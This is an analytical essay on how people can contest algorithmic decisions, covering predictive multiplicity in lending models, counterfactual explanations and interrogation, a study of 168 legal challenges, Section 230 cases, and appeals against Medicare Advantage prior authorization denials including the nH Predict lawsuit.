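The applicant's intuition may be mistaken too. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. People with very high but irregular incomes may be riskier borrowers than people who earn somewhat less.

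The argument is less convincing for Anchors. Suppose that, by the lender's own standard, everyone with large savings deserves a loan. That rule is then enough to establish that refusing an applicant with large savings was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this problem only because the rule doesn't cover its applicant. But the Anchor adds little to what the rule already establishes, and few such rules hold without exception. A high salary, for instance, may not make up for heavy debts.

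The German example also comes from an unusually bad model. Freiesleben and colleagues let it overfit its training data, and it classified only 68 percent of borrowers correctly. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70 percent of the borrowers in the data were good risks. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often real lenders' explanations look absurd.

### One refused loan and three kinds of evidence

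Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to overturn a decision. To illustrate each, suppose Leila applies for a £10,000 loan. The lender's model gives her a score of 0.76, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so the lender refuses her.

**Incorrect feature values.** Leila's file lists a debt of £6,000 that she has already paid off. When the lender removes it and runs the model again, her score rises to 0.84, above the threshold. The lender could then defend its refusal only by casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else. To show that the refusal was wrong, Leila has to prove that she paid the debt, and the correction has to change the decision. If her score had risen only to 0.78, the refusal would have stood despite the error in her file.

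Now suppose the debt is real and everything in the file is correct. Equally accurate models can still give the same person conflicting predictions, which is called **predictive multiplicity**. It arises because developers make many choices that the data do not settle, such as which past borrowers to learn from, and some that are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. The lender varies these choices to train 100 models that perform about equally well. Sixty refuse Leila and 40 approve her.

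If approval is the epistemically correct decision, the 60 models that refuse her are wrong, and if refusal is correct, the 40 that approve her are wrong. Either way, a lender that picks a model at random has at least a 40 percent chance of picking one that misjudges her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of misjudging a person is at least the minority's share of the possible models. They require the alternatives to come from the lender's own training process, so that the lender cannot dismiss them as models it would never have used. The lender must also choose them without looking at the applicant's data, which stops either side from picking favourable ones.

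The split among the 100 models shows that the lender had little basis for preferring refusal to approval. That seems a better reason to review Leila's case than to reverse the decision automatically. It doesn't mean there is a 40 percent chance that the refusal was wrong, because the minority's share can never exceed one half and the split doesn't show which side is right. Even if all the models had agreed, the refusal could still be wrong. They learned from the same past borrowers, and if those data make people who recently moved to the country look less likely to repay than they are, every model may make the same mistake.

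**Neglected overruling evidence.** Finally, suppose the file is correct and all 100 models give Leila about a 0.76 chance of repaying. She has just signed a contract for a permanent, better-paid job, but the lender's form has no place for it. If people with her record and such a contract repay 84 percent of the time, the lender should approve her by its own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. Their own example is a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts and handwritten notes.

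But nobody in Leila's case knows the 84 percent figure. The lender has never collected data on job contracts, so she has to persuade someone that her contract matters enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This is true for a threshold of 0.50, but not for 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.82 probability of repaying, based on the data the lender now uses. It approves them all, and 18 default. If it then asks everyone about job contracts, it may find that 50 of them have a probability of 0.86 and the other 50 have 0.78. It approves the first 50, of whom 7 default, and refuses the rest, of whom 39 would have repaid. The number of wrong decisions rises from 18 to 46.

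The lender still gains. Its threshold of 0.80 implies that a default costs it four times as much as turning away a good borrower, and on that scale its losses fall from 72 to 67. Asking everyone for more information can therefore hurt applicants as a group, but letting refused applicants volunteer it avoids this.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all this evidence, although the Court of Justice has not gone that far.

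### How often do good models disagree?

If equally good models disagreed about nearly everyone, a lender could not reconsider every such case. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues examined data connected with COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. About 52 percent of people received conflicting predictions across more than two million comparably accurate decision trees. Training only 500 models in the ordinary way revealed conflicts for 48 percent, so a lender would not need millions of models to detect most of them.

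Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement. They built 78 similarly accurate alternatives to RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and tested them on people released in 2019. Nearly 70 percent of these people got the same prediction from every model, and two models chosen at random agreed 91 percent of the time.

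The two results are compatible. The 52 percent includes anyone for whom even one of two million models gives a different result from the rest. Singh and Castillo had far fewer models. They also set requirements, such as that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score, which may have made the models more alike. For an individual, a more useful figure is the share of models in the minority, which Frohnapfel and colleagues call the *conflict ratio*. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and Leila's is 0.4.

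In Catalonia, the models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. This makes multiplicity a weaker reason to overturn decisions, because every threshold has people close to it. If the lender approved everyone with a conflict ratio above 0.3, it would in effect lower its threshold, and the people just below the new one would have much the same complaint.

The conflict ratio also doesn't show how far apart the models' scores are. The 100 models might all put Leila between 0.78 and 0.82, in which case they agree about her and she is near the line. Or they might range from 0.45 to 0.95, in which case the lender's data are of very little use in predicting whether she will repay. The ratio could be 0.4 in both cases, but a second look is much more likely to find something in the second. A lender that reports disagreement should therefore report how far apart the scores are, as well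 as how the models split.

Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreements between models by giving each person the most favourable score from any of them, an approach they compare to a built-in appeal. This policy wrongly classed 27.8 percent of people who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 43 percent under ordinary models of the same type. But the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17 to 31.1 percent.

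Singh and Castillo justify the policy by the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The policy would be harder to justify to a lender, because Leila would get her loan, but so would someone whom 99 of the 100 models refuse. The more models the lender trained, the more lenient it would have to be.

### A reason to review or a reason to reverse?

Huang and Grote also conclude that counterfactual explanations are a poor basis for contesting decisions, but their argument concerns what people could do with them. Most refusals have many true counterfactual explanations. Leila might have got her loan if she had owed less, earned more, or asked for £8,000 instead of £10,000. If the lender tells her only that she should have asked for less, she won't find out about the false debt, and a lender that wants to avoid disputes has an incentive to give that explanation. For data errors, Huang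 and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing applicants their records and asking whether they are right. This is consistent with what Freiesleben and colleagues say about incorrect feature values.

The two papers differ on how much evidence a person needs. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should overturn a decision, which Huang and Grote call the *overturn standard*. Huang and Grote instead adopt a *triggering standard*, which requires only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review. By that standard, the applicant who would have done better by asking for 1,382 might have a case, because the strange explanation is a fair reason for a member of staff to read the application, even though it does not prove that the refusal was wrong. The lower standard seems right for starting a review, because the lender has the data and the model and can then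 look for stronger evidence.

Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Suppose a man with Leila's exact application would have got the loan. Huang and Grote think a fact like this can be enough on its own to contest a decision. It might not show an error as Freiesleben and colleagues define it, because sex may help predict repayment in the lender's data. An explanation can therefore be good evidence that a decision was unlawful even if it is poor evidence that the decision was inaccurate.

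An explanation can show that a decision was wrong, but only if someone asks the right question. A lender's model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted if she had been a white man. Changing only her race or only her sex might not reveal this, because the model might still have rejected her. With ten characteristics that the lender is not allowed to use, there are 1,023 combinations to check, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

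Explanations can also help people find stronger evidence. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Freiesleben and colleagues would call his diagnosis overruling evidence. He would hardly have known to mention it unless the hospital had told him that the prediction depended on his diet, and even then he needed some medical knowledge to see the connection.

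Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker's help. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), who had earlier proposed counterfactual explanations, had already called for interactive methods that make decisions easier to contest.

### What if the lender disagrees, or a person decides?

Everything Freiesleben and colleagues say about overturning decisions assumes that the lender wants to lend to people who will repay. The lender may care more about profit, and a customer who repays early can be worth less to it than one who keeps paying late fees. Or it may say that its rule is to approve whoever scores above 0.80 on the model it uses. Under that rule, what 99 other models would have predicted about Leila is irrelevant.

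The lender would find the false debt harder to dismiss, since it can hardly claim that it meant to judge her by a debt she does not have. Credit law also requires false entries to be corrected, whatever the lender's principles, but it does not require anyone to train 100 models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial and leave open who would then provide the evidence and who would mediate.

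It is also difficult to show that a decision was wrong when a human makes the final choice, as often happens. Huang and Grote explicitly exclude such cases, and Freiesleben and colleagues define the actual decision without including a human. Suppose a loan officer sees Leila's score of 0.76, reads her file and refuses her. The split among the models shows only that the officer received unreliable advice, and he can reply that he refused her for other reasons. His involvement weakens the other two kinds of evidence less. A false debt misleads a person reading the file as easily as it misleads a model, and an officer can consider a job contract that the form has no place for.

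Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for people with high conflict ratios. That would direct the officer's attention to where it is most useful, but only if he knows who those people are. A score of 0.76 looks the same on his screen whether the models agree or split 60 to 40. The researchers suggest that developers give deployers a tool that reveals the disagreement, and they see this as one way to meet the AI Act's rules on reporting accuracy. Leila would not see the result unless the lender chose to show it to her.

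## What evidence do successful challenges rest on?

Leila's three arguments show what evidence ought to change a lender's mind. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 challenges to decisions involving an algorithm and looked at what people had when they won. He concludes that a good explanation made little difference to the outcome, while access to evidence was associated with success almost everywhere.

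Stewart distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail. A woman whom a lender has refused could run into any of them:

1. The lender gives no reason for the refusal.
2. It gives a reason, such as too much debt for her income, but she cannot see the figures it used or how it treated similar applicants.
3. She has evidence that the figures are wrong, but nobody will hear an appeal.
4. The lender hears appeals but has no rules about what counts as an error, so its reviewer can reject any of them.
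5. The reviewer agrees that the figures were wrong, but nobody changes the decision.

Laws that require explanations deal with the first problem, and Stewart thinks lawmakers and researchers have mostly gone no further. He is too hard on American credit law when he says it gives people no way to verify a decision. Borrowers can't test the lender's model, but they can check and dispute their credit files. They are more likely to run into the last problem, because winning a dispute does not reopen the application.

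### What the winners had

Stewart looked for cases in two legal databases, the published actions of five US federal agencies, and collections kept by academics, journalists and campaigners. The cases run from 2012 to 2025 and concern jobs, credit and insurance, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. Most are American. Stewart included a case only if an algorithm mattered to the decision and the people affected, or someone acting for them, brought a formal challenge.

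He graded each case by how much the challengers learned about the system. With full access, they had the system's inputs and outputs, and either its logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. With partial access, they saw results or could infer a pattern from them, as in Derek Mobley's suit against Workday. With no access, the system stayed opaque to them throughout. He counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding against the deployer, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

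| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

In the one success without access, public anger and pressure from legislators made California reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

Stewart also graded the explanations deployers gave. Among challengers with some access to evidence, 94 percent of those with a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 92 percent of those with a vague one and 94 percent of those with none. All four challenges with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

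In the successful cases, evidence let people check the data about themselves, compare their treatment with that of others, or see what happened when an input changed. The expert in Vienna wanted CK to have 25 comparable cases so that CK could make this kind of comparison with others. The case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, also rested on comparison. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could show from results across many applicants that the company's software screened out older people, and iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the claim.

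### Claims that the law bars

According to Stewart, a challenger must obtain evidence, and the law must then recognise her claim. All six challenges that failed despite full access were suits against online platforms, and he attributes the failures to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages because it screened them. Under the law, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), one of Stewart's six cases, the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 to an algorithm. The plaintiff's father, a pastor, died in the 2015 shooting at a church in Charleston. She argued that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had shown the killer racist content and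 helped to radicalise him. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim because arranging other people's content is part of publishing, much as an editor chooses stories for the front page.

The plaintiff in *M.P.* never saw Facebook's algorithm, although Stewart reads the platform cases as showing that people can have all the evidence and still lose. The court dismissed her suit on the complaint alone, so it assumed her factual allegations were true and Facebook did not have to produce any evidence. It added that she would have lost even without Section 230, because she had not plausibly alleged that Facebook's design caused the murder. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), another of the six, the Supreme Court did not rule on Section 230 and sent the case back because the complaint stated little if any claim under other law.

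In these cases, the legal hurdle came before the evidence. If a court thinks the law bars a claim, it can end the case before *discovery*, when each side must hand over documents. A New York appeals court considered this timing essential when it dismissed claims against social media companies over a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. It wrote that dismissal "after years of discovery and litigation" would defeat the purpose of the law (Goldman, 2025, *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*). The state's highest court ended the cases in November 2026. It relied on Section 230 for some of the companies, but for Meta, Google and Reddit it held that the gunman's own actions broke the chain of causation (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*).

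Some plaintiffs may now get further because of the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which arose from thousands of suits over features that allegedly addict young users. The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Meta must therefore normally wait for a final judgment before appealing a trial judge's decision to let a claim continue, and the plaintiffs can seek documents in the meantime. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 would eventually defeat, which gives them a reason to remove users' speech.

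Section 230 should matter less to a borrower or a patient, because it protects companies from liability for what other people say. A lender calculates its own score, and no third party wrote the false line in Rebecca Green's letter. Defamation suits over chatbots are beginning to test the same point. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit against Google over false accusations that its chatbot Bard allegedly made about him. Section 230 can still affect decisions about people's opportunities. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists housing discrimination among the claims that courts have dismissed under it.

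### Does evidence win cases, or do strong cases get evidence?

Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may grant discovery more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies that face embarrassing documents often settle regardless of the merits. People also give up when the evidence is against them. Suppose 200 rejected applicants obtain their records, 150 find nothing wrong and drop the matter, and 47 of the remaining 50 win. A study of finished cases would report a success rate of 94 percent, although fewer than a quarter of the people who obtained their records won.

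Government agencies had access to evidence in every finished case they brought. Unlike a refused applicant, they can demand a company's data, so their successes are a poor guide to the applicant's chances of success.

The grading adds to the problem. Stewart graded every case himself. When he regraded 50 cases two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access 94 percent of the time. This shows he was consistent, but not that anyone else would agree with him. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific claim, such as that the system penalised people over 50, and no access if their claims were general. Specific claims are more likely to succeed regardless of access, so this rule tends to put strong cases in the group with access.

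In several cases, the challengers were suing for access to data or algorithms. Drivers for Uber and Ola went to court in the Netherlands to get their data, and a French court ordered the disclosure of an algorithm for unemployment benefits. Stewart counts these as successes with access to evidence, but the success in each case was getting the access. He also lists CK's case as a success with full access, although the Court of Justice did not require the company to disclose its algorithm. He seems to count the New York comptroller's audit of the city's hiring rules twice as a successful challenge, and he counts Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool after an internal audit once.

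Some challengers may have had no evidence because their cases ended early, rather than failing because they had no evidence. Of the 13 failed cases without access in Stewart's list, arbitration ended three suits by drivers against Uber and Lyft, and the Federal Trade Commission took no action on two complaints.

Stewart's figures are also inconsistent. He classes 126 of the 168 cases as blocked mainly by a lack of evidence, yet 140 had at least some access. Since 102 challenges succeeded and only 42 cases fall outside the 126, at least 60 of the challenges he calls blocked succeeded. Perhaps he means only that evidence was the main thing these people had to fight for. His table of outcomes has 8 failures with access and 10 without, but his table on explanations has 7 and 12. Counting the individual cases in his list gives success rates of 46 out of 52 for full access, 48 out of 49 for partial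 access and 1 out of 14 for none. By any of these counts, people with access succeeded much more often than people without it.

The result on explanations is weaker than it looks. Without the platform cases, Stewart's table contains 102 finished challenges with access, and 101 of them succeeded, so a better explanation could barely improve anyone's chances. The more useful finding is that hardly anyone in the study won with an explanation alone, while people did well with results or patterns even when they never saw how the system worked.

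### Letting the refused person ask the questions

Stewart bases his proposed remedy, *counterfactual interrogation*, on that finding. It lets the applicant choose the changes and see what each one does to her score, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the lender chooses which change to describe. Huang and Grote suggest something similar with a case worker's help, but Stewart works out the procedure in more detail.

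If an employer used an algorithm to help reject an applicant, it would have to tell her, and she would have 30 days to ask for access to a test page. There she could change her application and resubmit it up to 50 times to the version of the model that had rejected her. The page would show a score, a margin of uncertainty and her percentile rank, but nothing about how the model works. A standard set of 10 to 15 tests would cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, and she could use the rest to test her own suspicions, for instance about a career gap. If the employer had not kept that version of the model, the adjudicator would presume in her favour.

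Any of four results would give her grounds for an appeal:

- A change turns the rejection into an acceptance.
- A change moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- She is within 10 points of the cut-off, and a change moves her by more than 5.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with age.

The employer would then have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. It could not avoid this by saying that a recruiter had made the final decision. Stewart argues that the employer should explain why the score is so sensitive if it influenced the recruiter, or why it uses the tool if it did not.

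Stewart illustrates this with Maria, a hypothetical 58-year-old applicant for a senior engineering job. She scores 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. She makes four changes, one at a time.

| Change to Maria's application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
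| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

The graduation year is her best evidence, because it is a good clue to her age and changing it gets her past the cut-off. This may be evidence of age discrimination, although, like the odd loan result in the German data, it does not prove that she deserved to pass.

The employer could still raise some objections. When Maria changed her graduation year, her CV still claimed 25 years of experience, so the model was scoring somebody who had apparently started work long before graduating. The new name suggested a different sex and a different ethnicity, so she can't tell which mattered. The last change did more than reword the CV, because Spring Boot and REST are different technologies from J2EE and SOAP, and an employer may have good reason to want experience with the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to make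 no difference, and leaves that question to the adjudicator.

The test page would let Leila show that she was refused the loan because of the false debt in her file, but it would not help with her new job contract, which she could not enter on the page.

### Would it work in practice?

The thresholds might let almost everybody appeal. Stewart estimates that about 40 percent of changes would trigger a review at a threshold of 10 percentile points, and about 8 percent at 20. His threshold is 15. Even at 8 percent, if each change were independent, someone who tried 12 changes would have a 63 percent chance of finding grounds for an appeal, and someone who used all 50 would have a 98 percent chance. Stewart proposes presuming the employer at fault until it proves otherwise, and grounds that are this easy to find are a poor reason to do so. They would be tolerable if an appeal only meant that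 a recruiter read the application.

Applicants could also use the test page to learn how to get past the software. Stewart replies that 50 queries would explore less than 1 percent of the possibilities in a typical model, but a cheat doesn't need to explore them all. If a lender's income requirement lies between zero and £64,000, an applicant who halves the range each time can find it to the nearest £1,000 in six queries. Maria knows which terms to put in her next CV after four. Stewart would also limit people to ten queries a month across all their applications, which would make cheating harder. Taken literally, though, that limit would prevent Maria from using most of her 50 queries in the 30 days, or even finishing a standard set of more than ten.

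Since 1968, civil rights groups in the United States have tested for housing discrimination by sending out pairs of testers who differ only in a characteristic such as race. Stewart finds that the gaming people predicted never happened. A job applicant has tried the same method on hiring software. According to the federal agency's complaint against iTutorGroup, a woman applied again with a later date of birth after the company rejected her, and got an interview.

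Deployers might also cheat. Carmakers have built engines that ran cleanly only during emissions tests, and a company could make its model ignore a changed name whenever the query came from the test page. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators, compulsory logs and penalties. These measures would need a more active regulator than the one that enforces New York City's hiring rules.

Stewart compares the cost of his scheme with that of credit disputes. About 4 percent of American borrowers file a dispute each year, and each one costs $5 to $10 to handle. At that rate, 14 of the 350 applicants whom the Denver recruiter never considered would test their scores. Running a model 700 more times costs little. But the appeals would probably cost much more than $10 each, because it is harder to decide whether a model treats older engineers fairly than whether a debt belongs to the right person.

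Companies would keep their formulas secret, so trade secrets are a smaller obstacle here than to demands for the algorithm. Crenshaw objects that applicants could work out how a model operates from its scores, which is a somewhat reasonable concern if they cooperate. One person with 50 queries would learn little, but 100 people could pool 5,000. Stewart rates this risk as medium to high and relies on software to spot suspicious patterns.

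It is less clear that the people who most need such a tool would use it. They would have to suspect a particular factor, think of a fair way to test it and argue about the result. Stewart concedes that most would probably need help, and suggests automatic tests, plain-language reports, and trained staff at libraries and job centres. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactuals promise to empower individuals but leave them dependent. Stewart's own evidence from housing supports her, because trained testers do the testing, not the people looking for homes.

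Stewart's paper describes no trial with real applicants. A small one would be easy to run. Researchers could plant a known fault in a hiring model, give rejected volunteers 50 queries each, and count how many find the fault with and without a trained helper.

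## What do appeals against insurance denials reveal?

Few people sue over a decision that software influenced, but Americans appeal to their health insurers hundreds of thousands of times a year. Many of these appeals concern *prior authorization*, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before paying for it. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care that patients don't need. For example, if a hospital doctor wants to send an elderly patient to a nursing facility for rehabilitation, the insurer looks at her medical records and decides whether the stay is medically necessary. The insurer can approve a request, approve part of it (such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions) or deny it.

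AI software can approve routine requests immediately, compare medical records with the insurer's coverage rules, flag requests for closer review, or predict how many days of care a patient will need. The patient sees the decision but usually not the software's part in it.

The fullest figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research nonprofit KFF, analyses what these insurers reported to the government. In 2024 the insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization determinations and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials at least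 in part.

That comes to about 380,000 reversals, which is 81 percent of appeals, 9.3 percent of denials and 0.7 percent of all determinations. None of these percentages is the share of denials that were wrong, though critics of the insurers will naturally quote the 81 percent and insurers the 0.7 percent.

### How many denials were wrong?

Suppose that every reversal corrected an error and that every denial the insurers upheld on appeal was right. Then at least 9.3 percent of denials were wrong and at least 2.2 percent were right. Nobody appealed the other 88.5 percent, so nobody examined them again. The total share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 97.8 percent, if they were all wrong.

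Narrowing the range requires knowing how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong denial than a right one. Insurers reversed about 4.2 appealed denials for each one they upheld. If people were *k* times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one, there were about 4.2/*k* wrong denials for each right one among all denials.

| How likely people were to appeal a wrong denial, compared with a right one | Share of all denials that were wrong |
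|---|---|
| Equally likely | 81% |
| 4 times as likely | 51% |
| 10 times as likely | 29% |
| 40 times as likely | 9% |

Neither end of the table is believable. The first row requires doctors to have no idea which of their patients have a good case, and the last requires people to appeal nearly every wrong denial. But nobody has measured *k*, and a reader who thinks it is 4 will judge the insurers very differently from one who thinks it is 10.

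Several things raise or lower *k*. Appeals take time, so a doctor's office will tend to file them for patients whose records clearly support the request. This raises the overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that insurers reverse, without making the other denials any more likely to be wrong. But patients who badly need the care may be too ill to appeal, or their doctors may have no staff to spare for it. If software that drafts appeals becomes common, the mix of appealed cases will change, and the overturn rate could fall even if insurers decide cases the same way.

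It is also doubtful that every reversal corrected an error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. For example, a surgeon asks for approval of a back operation but forgets to attach the notes showing that the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The insurer refuses, the surgeon appeals with the notes, and the insurer approves. The refusal was reasonable given what the insurer had, but it was wrong about the patient and delayed her operation. Similarly, the lender was wrong about Leila because its form had no place for her job contract. If half the reversals were of this kind, not counting them as errors would reduce the lower limit to 4.6 percent.

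### Three insurance markets in 2025

Since March 2026, insurers in several government-regulated markets have had to publish their own prior authorization figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles those from the largest insurers in three markets: Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care (private plans that run much of the public insurance program for people on low incomes), and the federal Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

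| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| ACA marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Medicare Advantage insurers reverse the most denials on appeal. This may be because they make the most mistakes, but KFF mentions another explanation from the inspector general of the federal health department. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. An insurer that expects this review has a reason to look properly at the appeal, so a high overturn rate may partly be a sign of better oversight.

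The drop from 81 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025 may not be a real change either. The newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer's rate by its membership because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. Suppose two insurers have equal membership, and one reverses 900 of 1,000 appeals while the other reverses 40 of 100. Weighted by membership, their average overturn rate is 65 percent, although together they reversed 85 percent of appeals. Kaiser Permanente may have lowered the real average in this way. Its members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials in 2024, and in 2025 it reversed 40 percent of appealed denials, the lowest share of the six Medicare Advantage insurers.

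The missing counts also prevent the same calculation of limits for Medicaid or the marketplace. An insurer that reports reversing 0 percent of appeals may have rejected a thousand or received none. Proposed federal rules would require these counts, but still not a breakdown by type of treatment.

Denial rates are also hard to compare because insurers receive different numbers of requests per member. In the 2024 data, UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance Health denied 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members. UnitedHealth exempts some doctors with a good record from having to request approval, which removes many easy approvals from its figures.

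None of these data separate denials that AI influenced from the rest. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. That would help, but an insurer could still count a denial as a human decision if software recommended it and a doctor signed it.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

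The best-known dispute about AI and insurance denials concerns nH Predict, a program owned by UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. That July, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility, saying he could safely leave. His doctor was "dumbfounded", according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). The family appealed several times and lost, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Another patient, Dale Tetzloff, had a stroke, and the insurer stopped paying for his care after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but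 the insurer stopped paying again after 40 days.

The two men's estates sued in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accused UnitedHealth of overriding doctors with a model that it knew had a "90% error rate", and of relying on only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealing. The company denies both claims. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, explains that the 90 percent figure is the share of challenged denials that patients got reversed. Potter says posts were still repeating it as breaking news in September 2026.

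By the complaint's numbers, people would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the 90 percent figure. That figure is an even worse measure of errors by nH Predict, which estimates lengths of stay. Measuring those errors would require comparing the program's estimates with the number of days patients actually needed.

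The complaint's figure of 0.2 percent is also far below the 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials that people appealed across Medicare Advantage in 2024. The two figures may cover different kinds of denial, but the gap is a good reason not to apply the lower one to Medicare Advantage in general.

Lokken's case shows a weakness in the limits calculated from KFF's figures. He lost his appeals, so that calculation would count his denial as correct, which his family disputes. Tetzloff's first denial would count as a corrected error, although the correction gave him only a few more weeks of coverage.

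### What the insurer says, and what the court will decide

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists by training, follow patients through their stay. They may approve further coverage but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. UnitedHealth maintains that only these physicians deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for the patient's return home, for example by arranging home care or safety equipment.

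Coordinators also use the program's estimates to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. This could affect denials even if no physician ever sees a prediction. Suppose each review has a 10 percent chance of ending coverage. A patient reviewed three times would then have about a 27 percent chance of losing it. If the program's short estimates led coordinators to review some patients earlier and more often, those patients would lose coverage more often.

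In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and the court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what care anyone needed. The lawsuit will therefore not settle whether Lokken needed to stay, and a ruling on the promise would not show whether the program was accurate.

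UnitedHealth had also argued that none of the plaintiffs had finished Medicare's appeal process, which patients must normally do before they can sue, and that some had never appealed (Becker's, *UnitedHealth wants Medicare Advantage algorithm denials suit tossed*). The judge waived the requirement, finding that the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile (quoted in Snowbeck, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*). Without the waiver, the slowness of the appeal process would have protected the insurer from the suit.

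In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) settled much of what the company must show the plaintiffs. It has to hand over:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement;
- its policies on nursing facility claims since 2017, two and a half years before it began using the program;
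- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and documents from government investigations into its use of AI for this kind of care.

The company may withhold the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, which the court considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs can therefore investigate how people used the predictions but will struggle to test whether the predictions were accurate.

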